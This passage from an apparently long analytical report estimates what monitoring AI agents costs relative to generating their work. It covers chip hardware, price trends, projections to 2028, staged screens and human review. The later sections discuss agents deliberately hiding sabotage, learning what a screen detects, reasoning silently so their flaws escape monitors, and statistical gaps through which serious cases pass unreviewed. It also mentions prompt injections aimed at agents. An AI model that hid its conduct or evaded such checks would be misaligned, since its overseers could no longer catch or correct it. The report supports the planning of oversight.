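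Servers avoid most of this waste by writing many replies together. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares loading the parameters to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. With about 380 replies at once, Rubin would do enough arithmetic with each parameter to reach full speed. But each reply has its own record of the text so far, which the chip has to reread for every new token. Replies can't share this work, so memory bandwidth limits it however many replies the server handles together.

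Improving one part of a chip can therefore help one phase and do little for the other. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) simulated chips running a layer of GPT-3. Raising memory bandwidth from 800 to 2,000 gigabytes a second cut reading time by only 14.3%, and a further increase to 3,200 cut it by another 3.5%. Faster arithmetic sped up reading a lot but barely sped up writing.

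### How much more a written token costs

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of inefficiency in models that use tools, converts the cost of moving data into the arithmetic a chip could have done in the same time. The same idea gives a simple estimate for a busy server:

**Cost of writing a token ÷ cost of reading one = 1 + (bytes of history reread × chip's operations per byte) ÷ operations per token**

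Every token needs the same arithmetic whether the model reads it or writes it, but to write a token, the model must also reread its record of earlier tokens. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, so each token takes 200 billion operations, and its record grows by 50 kilobytes per token. After 10,000 tokens, the record is half a gigabyte. In the time it takes to reread that, a Rubin chip could do about 757 billion operations, which is 3.8 times the arithmetic for one token. Writing a token takes that time plus the time for the arithmetic itself, so it costs 4.8 times as much as reading one.

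The last column below is the ratio if a copy of the model reads each written token once, ignoring the verdict:

| History so far | Writing cost ÷ reading cost | Monitoring ratio in chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.4 | 73% |
| 10,000 tokens | 4.8 | 21% |
| 100,000 tokens | 39 | 2.6% |

OpenAI and Anthropic currently charge five times as much for output as for input, which is very close to the figure in the middle row. The match is partly luck, since a different model or history length would give a different estimate. The estimate also leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text being read, so the figure in the bottom row is probably too low.

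Still, the cost of generating an output token rises with every token of history before it, while the list price usually doesn't. For a developer that runs long-lived agents on its own chips, reading their work once may therefore cost less, relative to generating it, than list prices suggest.

Better model designs can have the opposite effect. If a new design halved the size of the record, writing after 10,000 tokens would cost 2.9 times as much as reading, and the ratio in the middle row would rise from 21% to 35%.

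The ratio is also higher when measured in electricity than in chip time. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that a chip draws more power while reading than while writing, but writing takes much longer. If reading drew twice as much power as writing, a ratio of 21% in chip time would be 42% in energy. This matters to developers who can get more chips but not more electricity.

### What cheaper reading or writing would do

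In the report's first worked example, an agent writes 100,000 tokens for $2.50. A copy of the model reads them for $0.50 and writes a verdict for $0.05. Changing the price of each phase gives these results:

| Change | Agent | Monitor | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 | $0.55 | 22% | $3.05 |
| Reading costs half as much | $2.50 | $0.30 | 12% | $2.80 |
| Writing costs half as much | $1.25 | $0.53 | 42% | $1.78 |
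| Both cost half as much | $1.25 | $0.28 | 22% | $1.53 |
| Writing costs twice as much | $5.00 | $0.60 | 12% | $5.60 |

When writing gets cheaper, the ratio of monitoring cost to generation cost nearly doubles, even though the check costs slightly less than before and the developer saves over 40% in total. The higher ratio is a problem only if the developer gives monitoring a fixed share of its spending, because that share now buys fewer checks per run.

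The last row has the same ratio as cheaper reading, but the developer pays almost twice as much in total. A memory shortage could have this effect. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that a worsening shortage of high-bandwidth memory has led NVIDIA to test versions of a future chip with much less of it. Writing depends more on this memory than reading does, so a shortage would probably raise the cost of writing more.

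Many hardware gains apply to both reading and writing. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Vera Rubin system costs about a tenth as much per million tokens as an earlier system. If reading and writing both became ten times cheaper, the ratio would stay at 22%.

The effects are smaller when the agent also reads a lot or the monitor also writes a lot. Suppose the agent reads 200,000 tokens of files, which adds $1.00 to its costs, and the monitor doesn't reread them. Halving the price of reading would then lower the ratio only from 16% to 10%, because the agent's costs would fall too. If the monitor instead writes twice as many tokens as the agent, the ratio is 220%, and halving the price of writing would raise it only to 240%.

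### Chips for reading

In September 2025, NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long inputs. The research firm SemiAnalysis considered chips with expensive high-bandwidth memory wasteful for this work, because reading uses little of the bandwidth. CPX would have had 128 gigabytes of a cheaper type of memory, with about a tenth of a standard Rubin's bandwidth but 60% of its arithmetic speed. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that CPX would cost only about a quarter as much to make as a standard Rubin.

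At those figures, CPX would do 2.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar of manufacturing cost. If customers got the full benefit, reading in the worked example would cost $0.21 instead of $0.50, and the ratio would fall from 22% to about 10%. The real saving would probably have been smaller, since manufacturing cost doesn't include electricity, the rest of the data centre or NVIDIA's profit margin.

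NVIDIA put CPX aside in March 2026 to concentrate on fast writing. In Tom's Hardware's interview transcript *GTC 2026* (2026), NVIDIA vice-president Ian Buck called CPX "still a good idea" but said existing chips were sufficient for reading. A provider can speed up reading by adding more of these chips, because the work divides easily. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reported that a similar chip might arrive with Feynman, a later generation.

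Reports since then conflict. Around the start of September, 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* relayed analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's finding that NVIDIA had restarted the project and planned to begin production in early 2027. In November, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had confirmed cancelling the CPX it announced earlier. The short item on this small Hungarian site doesn't mention the redesign, so the confirmation may apply only to the original chip.

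Even if the new version ships, it may cut costs less than the original was expected to. Kuo's version has 168 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 288 in a standard Rubin. Its arithmetic speed and power use are similar to Rubin's, so most of its savings would have to come from less memory and slower connections between chips. If it cost a quarter less than Rubin for the same reading speed, the ratio in the worked example would fall only from 22% to 17%.

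Demand for such a chip may grow anyway. Kuo estimates that processing input and building the record of it already account for more than half of AI inference work. Monitors add to that demand, as do agents that read large amounts of code.

### Chips for fast writing

NVIDIA has instead brought out Groq 3 LPX, a system based on technology from the chip company Groq. Each chip has only 500 megabytes of memory, but NVIDIA says that memory has a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, almost seven times Rubin's. It would take 576 of these chips, more than two full racks of 256, to hold as much data as one Rubin. NVIDIA announced in August that LPX was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud company to adopt it.

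The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured LPX writing 3,431 tokens a second after a 100,000-token input, according to NVIDIA, which supplied the system. Popular agent tools run at about 60 tokens a second. However, the test used Gemma 4 31B, which is much smaller than frontier models, and measured speed, not cost per token.

Fast writing can cost more per token. In Erdil's model of inference, a server that handles fewer replies at once can write each one faster, but it spreads the cost of loading the parameters over fewer tokens. Buck said that running a trillion-parameter model entirely on Groq's chips was possible but very expensive. Combining Groq's chips with Rubin chips makes it more economical, though he still expected the fast tokens to sell at a premium. daily.dev reports that the combined system could support prices as high as $45 per million tokens, slightly above GPT-6.2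 Astra's output price.

If developers pay extra to run their agents faster but keep their monitors on ordinary chips, their monitoring ratio will fall. In the table above, doubling the price of writing lowered the ratio to 12%. The ratio will rise if competition or later versions make fast hardware cheaper than ordinary chips for everyday writing. But Buck said LPX would add no value to some high-volume work, including offline jobs and ordinary chatbots, which standard Rubin systems can handle.

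Faster agents also write more before a slow monitor can flag a problem. At 60 tokens a second, an agent that never paused would write 108,000 tokens in 30 minutes, OpenAI's target time for issuing an alert. At 3,431 tokens a second, it would write about 6.2 million. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, so the difference would be smaller, but a developer might still have to pay for quicker checks.

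### Running the phases on separate machines

Providers can read on one set of machines and write on another. In one arrangement that NVIDIA describes, Rubin chips read the input and pass the resulting record to LPX chips, which write the reply. In another, the two types of chip work together to write each token, with Rubin rereading the record and LPX doing the calculations that need most of the parameters. daily.dev reports that Amazon's cloud business is similarly pairing its own Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras's WSE-3.

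Using separate machines for reading and writing lets a provider buy the cheapest hardware for each. A developer that expanded its monitoring could add reading machines without buying more of the expensive memory used for writing. But the separation helps writing too, because agents' writing no longer shares chips with the processing of long inputs. So it is unclear whether this practice alone will raise or lower the ratio.

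A third arrangement, speculative decoding, makes writing more like reading. A small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that fit its own predictions. If it accepts four tokens per pass, it loads its parameters once for all four. This can make writing cheaper when the chip has arithmetic to spare. It would then raise the monitoring ratio, because it doesn't make a monitor's reading any cheaper.

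### Checks that can wait

A developer needs enough chips for its busiest hours, so some will be idle at other times. Suppose agents use all 10,000 of a developer's chips at the busiest time but 7,000 on average, and monitoring takes 20% as much chip time. Monitoring then needs 1,400 chips on average. If it can wait for quiet periods, it can use some of the 3,000 chips that are idle on average, and the developer doesn't have to buy more.

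Checks that must approve an action before it happens can't be postponed, so at the busiest time they would need another 2,000 chips, or the agents would have to slow down. Allowing a short delay may not help much either. If the busy period lasts four hours and a monitor must issue alerts within 30 minutes, its checks can't be postponed until night.

Using idle chips still costs something. They use more electricity when working, and the developer might otherwise have used them for research or sold the time at a discount. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, which gives a rough idea of how much outside customers can save.

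Busy chips can have spare capacity too. In the 10,000-token case above, a chip that is writing spends only about a fifth of its time on arithmetic. A monitor could use some of the rest to read, especially if it were a copy of the policy model and could share its parameters. In principle, reading every written token once would take up another fifth of the chip's time with arithmetic, without taking any from the agents, but the monitor would need memory for its own record and might slow the agents' replies. A provider that uses separate chips for reading and writing would lose this opportunity.

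### How hardware compares with the choice of monitor

In the worked example, the original CPX cuts the ratio by slightly more than half under the most favourable estimate, and halving the price of writing almost doubles the ratio. OpenAI's prices changed by more than this between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when its input price fell fourfold relative to its output price, but that took more than two years, and hardware was probably only part of the reason.

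Switching to a smaller monitor has a larger and more immediate effect than new chips. GPT-6 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can cost one-eightieth as much as Claude Fable 5.2. Moving from an Astra monitor to Sol would lower the ratio in the worked example from 22% to 5.5%. Even if cheaper writing then doubled the ratio to 11%, two thirds of the reduction would remain. Hardware matters most to developers that need a frontier monitor for all their agents' work, because they can't save money by switching to a smaller one.

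## Where could the ratio stand in 2028?

For agents, a ratio between 3% and 40% seems most likely by August 2028. If developers keep checking their agents to today's standard, OpenAI's ratio of roughly 20% could fall below 1% or stay where it is, depending on whether the monitor has to improve along with the agents. If developers check more thoroughly each year, it could reach 80%. The ratio for filters that catch dangerous requests is already much lower, about 1% in Anthropic's case, and will probably keep falling.

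### How the projection works

The projection starts from OpenAI's 20% and applies the earlier rule for yearly changes in price, coverage and depth once for each of the two years. It holds coverage constant, which fits OpenAI's definition because that definition compares monitoring with only the computing it monitors. Extending the system to more work would change the ratio only if the new work cost more or less to check than the work already monitored.

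The starting figure is one company's estimate for the work it considers riskiest. Another developer might start at 10% or 30%, which would halve the results below or raise them by half. Each of the five cases shows only what would follow if its assumptions held for two years.

| Case | What happens each year | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed monitor | The monitor gets five times cheaper, and the frontier price stays flat | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
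| 2. Frontier monitor | The monitor and the agent both follow the frontier price | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3. Deepening frontier monitor | The same, but depth doubles | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 4. Half fixed, half frontier | Half the bill gets five times cheaper, and half follows the frontier price | 20% | 12% | 10.4% |
| 5. Cheap agent, frontier monitor | The agent gets five times cheaper, and the monitor's price stays flat | 20% | 100% | 500% |

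### If the monitor can stay as it is

If a developer kept its monitor's capability fixed, in 2028 it would check its newest agents with a model no more capable than the one it used in 2026. It would save money because the price of that level of capability keeps falling.

Prices have recently fallen fast enough for a fivefold yearly drop, which means halving about every five months. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model called Terra performed competitively with GPT-5.5 at half the price, only about two months after GPT-5.5's release. This is a single comparison by the company selling both models, so it is weak evidence of the yearly rate. But if the lower price applies to input tokens, it would help a monitor more than savings from shorter answers.

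It is less certain that an old monitor would still be good enough. Anthropic sharply cut the cost of its filter for weapons-related requests, apparently without making it easier to break, which is encouraging. But the dangerous information that filter looks for changes less from year to year than agents do. METR found that monitors miss more misbehaviour as agents become more capable relative to them, at least when the monitors can't read the agents' reasoning. A ratio of 0.8% for agents would therefore require either that misbehaviour stays easy to recognise or that the developer accepts missing more of it.

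### If the monitor has to keep up

A developer with a frontier monitor upgrades the monitor whenever it upgrades its agents. Any price change affects both equally, so the ratio stays at 20%. OpenAI comes close to this. In March, its main monitor for coding agents ran on one of its most powerful models, and its monitoring lead prefers to rely mainly on the strongest models available.

The deepening case adds more thorough checks. Depth could double if the monitor read the agent's history more often, reasoned for longer or sent more runs to an investigator. OpenAI deepened its monitoring during 2026. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company's monitor reviewed agents' interactions after their sessions ended. By August, probes were checking every token as the agents worked. But this was partly a response to an emergency, and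 one expansion doesn't establish a yearly trend.

Less readable reasoning could force developers to monitor their models more thoroughly. Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as central to OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that its safeguards are adequate. If its models became harder to monitor, OpenAI would have to check them more thoroughly, find other evidence or accept a weaker argument. In a statement in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warned that if monitorability declined in future generations as it did in Astra, it would probably soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current systems.

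That warning doesn't mean the ratio will rise to 80%, because spending more on the same monitors may not recover the lost evidence. OpenAI is also studying whether it can reverse Astra's increased control over its written reasoning, and is investigating alternatives such as monitoring activations with probes. If probes work well enough, monitoring could improve at almost no extra cost.

The ratio could also stay at 20% while monitoring improved greatly. If each year the monitor's price fell fivefold and the developer made every check five times deeper, by 2028 it would get 25 times as much checking of a given quality for each unit of work. A developer that kept buying frontier monitors just to maintain its catch rate would have the same ratio.

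### If only part of the monitoring has to keep up

A staged system is likely to fall between these extremes. In OpenAI's system, the cheap checks may stay effective as their price falls, while the agents that investigate suspicious runs may need frontier ability. OpenAI has not published how much it spends on each stage, so the equal split in the table is only an illustration.

Of the initial 20%, 10 percentage points go to checks of fixed ability and 10 to frontier monitors. After one year, the fixed-ability checks have shrunk to 2 points and the frontier monitors are still at 10, for a total of 12%. After two years, the fixed-ability checks are down to 0.4 points, which gives 10.4%. Frontier monitors then account for 96% of monitoring spending. Even if the other checks became free, the ratio could not fall below 10%.

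The general formula is:

**Ratio after *t* years = 20% × [frontier share + (1 − frontier share) ÷ (yearly fall in price)^*t*]**

Here the frontier share is the part of today's monitoring bill that has to follow the frontier price. With prices falling fivefold a year, different shares give these results:

| Frontier share of today's bill | August 2027 | August 2028 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.8% | 0% |
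| 10% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 25% | 8% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% | 10.4% | 10% |
| 75% | 16% | 15.2% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Progress in the first year can therefore be misleading. With an equal split, the ratio falls by two fifths in the first year, from 20% to 12%. In the second year it falls only to 10.4%, rather than the 7.2% that another two-fifths drop would give, because most of the possible saving has already happened.

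A developer can still lower the floor by using its frontier monitors less. For instance, if better probes halved false alarms, the floor would drop to about 5%. Anthropic made savings of this kind when it added a cascade and then a probe. These savings come from redesigning the system, so their timing is hard to predict from a smooth yearly trend.

### If agents get cheap and monitors don't

In the last case, the developer keeps its agents at their 2026 level of ability as their price falls, but buys a new frontier monitor each year. A workload that costs $1 to generate and 20 cents to monitor in 2026 would cost 4 cents to generate two years later and still 20 cents to monitor. The ratio would rise from 20% to 500%, even though the total cost would fall from $1.20 to 24 cents.

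Developers can already produce ratios like this by mixing models. Generating 100,000 tokens with GPT-6 Sol costs $1.00. Having GPT-6.2 Astra read them and write a short verdict would cost $0.88, for a ratio of 88%.

A developer probably has little reason to pay for this across all its work, because an agent that hasn't improved shouldn't need a better monitor to catch its own mistakes. It might need one if the people attacking it improve. For example, a cheap agent that reads email might face prompt injections written by far more capable models, and its owner might want an equally capable monitor. For most routine work, the developer would probably let both models get cheaper, which would keep the ratio near 20%.

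### How much the price trend matters

The next table varies how fast the fixed-capability price falls each year. It leaves out the two cases in which everything follows the frontier price, because this rate doesn't affect them.

| Case | Year | Price falls 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed monitor | 2027 | 6.7% | 4% | 2% |
| | 2028 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Half fixed, half frontier | 2027 | 13.3% | 12% | 11% |
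| | 2028 | 11.1% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| Cheap agent, frontier monitor | 2027 | 60% | 100% | 200% |
| | 2028 | 180% | 500% | 2,000% |

For a fixed monitor, the 2028 ratio differs by a factor of 11 depending on whether the price falls threefold or tenfold. In the mixed case, the same difference in price changes the ratio by only one percentage point, while lowering the frontier share from 50% to 25% would reduce it by almost five points. A forecast of the mixed case would therefore benefit more from a better estimate of the frontier share than from a more precise price trend.

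The threefold rate may suit OpenAI's figure best, because the company measures its ratio in computing, not money. Cheaper chips and competition between providers reduce the price of a monitor but not the number of operations it performs. If frontier models continue to use about the same amount of computing per token, only algorithmic progress will lower the ratio for a fixed monitor. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this progress at about threefold a year, which would put the ratio at 2.2% in 2028. If frontier models use more computing per token than they do now, the ratio will be lower.

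The fall could also be slower than any rate in the table. The fivefold estimate covers only models that offered good value when they appeared. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the cost of reaching a given score at fixing software bugs fell only 1.6-fold a year, and the margin of error was wide enough that the cost may have risen. At that rate, a fixed monitor would cost 12.5% as much as the agent after one year and 7.8% after two.

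Holding the frontier price flat is another simplification, since leading models' prices have moved in both directions. The ratio for a fixed monitor would end at 3.2% instead of 0.8% if the frontier price halved each year, and at 0.2% if it doubled. Neither change would affect the ratio for a developer whose agent and monitor prices both move with the frontier price.

### Published forecasts of the cost

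Barclays analysts led by Ross Sandler expect monitoring to add about 18% to the AI industry's computing costs in both 2027 and 2028, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That would be $44 billion in 2027 and $76 billion in 2028.

The 2027 figure starts from $246 billion of computing, with $132 billion for training and $114 billion for inference. Barclays assumes that developers will monitor all the inference and about $104 billion of the training, because it expects almost every model to be more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol by then. Monitored computing therefore totals roughly $219 billion, and a 20% overhead on that is $44 billion. The overhead on all computing is slightly below 20% because the rules don't cover pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text.

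This forecasts how much computation developers will monitor and assumes the ratio stays at 20%, so it resembles the frontier-monitor case with much wider coverage. The 2028 bill would instead be about $40 billion if the ratio followed the mixed case, about $3 billion with a fixed monitor, and about $300 billion if depth doubled every year.

Barclays probably applies the 20% too broadly. OpenAI's figure is a share of inference computing, but the forecast applies it to all the computing in reinforcement learning and similar training, including the part that updates the model. If only half of that computing were inference, the 2027 bill would be $33 billion, or 13.5% of the industry's computing. The forecast also counts all inference, but in August OpenAI required monitoring only when a model used tools. Outside training and evaluation, it required monitoring only for Astra. The forecast also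 assumes every developer will spend as much as OpenAI.

The business research company Gartner (2026) expects growing complexity to raise the inference cost of each agentic workflow more than fivefold through 2028, even though model prices are falling. If unit prices fell fivefold over the same period, a fivefold rise in cost would mean that each workflow involved 25 times as much work. A monitor that read everything would also have to read about 25 times as much, so the forecast doesn't imply a lower ratio. The ratio would fall to 4% only if developers kept spending the same amount on monitoring each workflow, which would mean checking the work much less closely or paying much less for each check.

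Safety work's share of computing also differs from the monitoring ratio. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. The 6% presumably includes safety research as well as monitoring, and it is a share of research computing, not of the work that Anthropic monitors. The two measures could move in opposite directions.

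### How far to trust a two-year extrapolation

Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

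Some of the errors were large. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. The median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them.

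Todd blames his early errors partly on being unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. His experience is a reason to take recent trends seriously, even when they lead to results that look extreme.

Extrapolating the steepest recent price trend would have been a mistake. Epoch's fastest estimate was a 900-fold fall per year. A forecaster who applied that rate to a fixed monitor would have expected the ratio to fall from 20% to about 0.02% in a year. Later estimates from Gundlach and colleagues were much closer to a tenfold fall per year.

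If AI progress keeps beating expectations, the ratio could rise or fall. Small models would become good monitors sooner, which would lower it. But agents might also learn sooner to reason silently and hide flaws, which would raise the cost of catching those flaws or make some of them impossible to catch. In 2026, Astra passed a level of silent reasoning that researchers had predicted for 2028. Todd's record is therefore a reason to widen the range of possible ratios rather than shift it up or down.

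Forecasts of what models can do also differ from forecasts of what companies will choose to do. Companies choose how closely to monitor outputs and what share of them to cover, and a single incident can change those choices. In early July 2026, a forecaster extrapolating from OpenAI's past spending would have had little reason to expect the expansion that followed in August. Fast technical progress doesn't always change organisations quickly. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but were right that it would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

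The record is limited evidence because it covers only 18 months and many of the forecasts concerned the same surge in ability, so their errors are not independent. Extrapolating for two years also compounds any mistake in the yearly rate. If prices fall threefold a year instead of fivefold, a forecast of a fixed monitor's cost will be too low by a factor of 1.7 after one year and 2.8 after two.

### Which outcomes are likeliest

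The probabilities below are the author's rough judgements. They apply to a developer that monitors the same kinds of work in August 2028 as it does now. The ranges are wide, and each result in the first table falls into a different one. Agent oversight starts at OpenAI's 20%, and misuse filtering starts at the 1% that Anthropic reported for weapons-related requests.

| Change in the ratio by August 2028 | Closest case | Agent oversight | Author's probability | Misuse filtering | Author's probability |
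|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls more than 7-fold | Fixed monitor | Below 3% | 5% | Below 0.14% | 30% |
| Falls 1.4- to 7-fold | Half fixed, half frontier | 3% to 14% | 35% | 0.14% to 0.7% | 35% |
| Changes less than that, or rises by up to 2-fold | Frontier monitor | 14% to 40% | 35% | 0.7% to 2% | 20% |
| Rises 2- to 10-fold | Deepening frontier monitor | 40% to 200% | 20% | 2% to 10% | 10% |
| Rises more than 10-fold | Cheap agent, frontier monitor | Above 200% | 5% | Above 10% | 5% |

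Misuse filtering has about a two-in-three chance of becoming clearly cheaper relative to generation. Developers can keep using a small monitor because what they want to block changes slowly. However, the relative cost may fall less than fivefold a year, because Anthropic has already made the largest one-off savings and the second stage of its filter is a small model. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of the least capable group of models fell only 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 1% overhead would fall to about 0.35% in 2028, compared with 0.04% if it fell fivefold a year.

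Developers may also use some of the savings to filter more subjects. Requests for help with hacking are harder to sort than requests about nerve agents, because security professionals ask for many of the same things as attackers. The possibility of this expansion accounts for most of the 35% chance that the ratio for misuse filtering stays about the same or rises.

For agent oversight, the ratio has about a 40% chance of clearly falling. The early stages of a cascade should get cheaper, and better probes could reduce the number of runs that need an investigator. The ratio is unlikely to fall below 3%, because almost the whole system would have to stop depending on frontier models. OpenAI seems to prefer to keep relying on them, and its newest agents are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

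A ratio near today's is about as likely. Developers that save money on simple checks could usefully spend it on monitoring teams of agents or checking actions before they take effect. The ratio could more than double if readable reasoning declines further or another serious incident leads developers to check more. This seems less likely because a developer whose monitoring cost 80% as much as its agents would have strong reasons to restrict the agents, check less work or accept a lower catch rate. For monitoring to cost several times as much as the agents, developers would probably have to use frontier monitors on large amounts of cheap work.

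### What would change these probabilities

A new estimate from OpenAI for the same kinds of work would be the most useful evidence. If the company reported 10% or less by August 2027 and still caught at least as large a share of simulated attacks, the author's probability of a clear fall in the ratio by 2028 would rise from 40% to about 70%. If it reported 30% or more, that probability would drop to about 20%. The estimate would be even more useful if broken down by stage, because it would show how much of the monitoring cost could fall as small models get cheaper.

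OpenAI already tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It could also keep one monitor unchanged and test it against each new generation of agents. A steady catch rate would favour the fixed-monitor case, while a falling rate would suggest that monitors have to improve as agents do. The evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measure how much a model's reasoning reveals, could give a similar warning if developers repeated them with each release. If Astra's decline reversed, a large rise in the ratio would be less likely.

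Public data on computing could show the trend more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers measure how well they oversee their agents' actions and how they allocate computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours behind every workload, and their example log lists monitoring as its own category. Anyone with access to such a log could divide the monitoring chip-hours by those used for the monitored work. If the public version combined monitoring with other activities, only auditors could make that calculation.

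These disclosures would need to show what kind of work the developer was doing. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company that slows its AI development cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. If customers' chats cost less to check than research agents, the company's average ratio would fall even if each check cost the same as before.

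## How much oversight could developers afford in each case?

By 2028, a developer that spends 5% as much on monitoring as on its agents could afford to thoroughly check all of the agents' work, about half of it, or almost none, depending on which projected case comes true. A cheap first screen can make the same budget go several times further, but only against misbehaviour that the screen can detect. People also have to review what the monitors find, and their time doesn't get cheaper when computing does.

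### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose that fully checking every run would cost 20% as much as generating the runs, and that the developer's budget is 5%. It could then check a random quarter of the runs. If a full check catches 90% of bad runs, the developer would find 22.5% of them:

**Share of bad runs found = share of runs checked × share of bad runs a full check catches**

The developer could instead spend 1% on a quick screen of every run and the remaining 4% on full checks of the fifth of runs that the screen flags. If that fifth includes 95% of the bad runs and full checks catch 90% of those, the developer would find 85.5% of all bad runs. That is 3.8 times as many as it would find by spending the whole 5% on full checks of runs chosen at random.

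The next table applies the 5% budget to the 2028 projections. It uses each projected ratio as the cost of fully checking every run and assumes the screen still costs 1%.

| Case | Cost of fully checking everything | Random sample: runs checked | Random sample: bad runs found | With a screen: runs that can get a full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed monitor | 0.8% | 100% | 90% | No screen needed |
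| Half fixed, half frontier | 10.4% | 48% | 43% | 38% |
| Frontier monitor | 20% | 25% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Deepening frontier monitor | 80% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5% |
| Cheap agent, frontier monitor | 500% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The more a full check costs, the more selective the screen has to be. If a full check costs 80% as much as the run itself, the screen has to rank nearly all the bad runs among the most suspicious 5%. Anthropic's filter for weapons-related requests escalates about that share, but agents' misbehaviour is harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

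Holding the catch rate at 90% probably makes the first row look too good, since a 2026 monitor may miss more of what 2028 agents do. It probably also makes the fourth row look too bad, because a check four times as deep should catch more.

### When the screen misses the worst cases

Suppose 100 runs go wrong, 95 through carelessness and five because an agent deliberately hid what it was doing. A screen that recognised every careless run but no hidden ones would send 95% of the bad runs on for review. The developer would find about 86 of the 100, but none of the five hidden runs, which matter most. With a random sample, the developer would find only about 22 of the 100, but would have a 22.5% chance of finding each hidden run.

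For any one kind of misbehaviour, the screen beats random sampling only if it flags more than 25% of the cases. If hidden sabotage looks exactly like ordinary work, the screen will flag about 20% of it, and the developer will find 18% of all such sabotage. If agents or attackers have learned what the screen looks for, the share found could be close to zero.

Randomly sampling the runs that the screen clears would help catch repeated sabotage. If the developer spent 3% on the most suspicious 15% of runs and 1% on a random sample of the others, it would have about a 5% chance of catching each run that the screen wrongly cleared. If an agent got the same kind of sabotage past the screen in 20 runs, the developer would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one. It could then search for the rest and retrain the screen.

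### The part that computing doesn't make cheaper

Suppose a developer's agents complete one million runs a day and the monitors flag 0.05% of them for human review. At 15 minutes each, those 500 reviews would take 125 hours a day. Covering them seven days a week would take about 22 full-time staff. Five times as many runs would require 625 hours of review a day and about 109 staff.

Reviewers cost little compared with computing, at least for now. At $100 an hour, the 125 hours would cost $12,500 a day. If each run cost $2.50 to generate, as in the earlier worked example, this would be 0.5% of the agents' cost. The percentage rises as agents get cheaper:

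**Review cost ÷ generation cost = share of runs reviewed × cost of a review ÷ cost of a run**

If a run cost 10 cents, the same reviews would add 12.5%, more than twice the whole 5% budget.

The number of flags can also grow faster than a company can hire reviewers. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz notes that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI was $14 in late March 2026 and rose roughly 40-fold by mid-August. If flags had grown in proportion, 500 reviews a day would have become about 20,000. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of runs, since runs also get longer and model prices change.

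Developers have people review only a tiny share of the work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people review at most about one transcript in a million. The paper infers from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review. At one million runs a day, that would be 10 to 100 reviews a day.

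At 15 minutes each, reviewing all of Anthropic's flags would take 25,000 hours a week, the work of 625 full-time staff. Reviewing 50 of them would take about 12.5 hours.

### How far can automated investigators replace reviewers?

AI agents often do the first review of a flagged run. They can gather the surrounding files, compare what the agent did with what the user asked for, and dismiss obvious false alarms. Anthropic's numbers suggest that automation can already handle nearly all of this work by volume, but they don't show how many of the dismissed flags were serious.

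People can't easily answer that question with spot checks. Suppose reviewers examine 200 random flags that the investigators dismissed and find nothing serious. A standard statistical rule puts the 95% confidence limit at about three divided by the sample size, so up to about 1.5% of dismissed flags could still be serious. With 100,000 flags a week, that could mean 1,500 serious cases. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews, or 750 hours, and could still leave 100 serious cases a week.

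Simulated attacks are a cheaper test, because the developer knows which transcripts are bad and can follow them through every stage of the pipeline. But the developer has to count how many of those transcripts reach a person, not just how many the first monitor flags. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators check how many flagged runs the pipeline discards before a reviewer sees them, and whether reviewers respond quickly enough to prevent harm.

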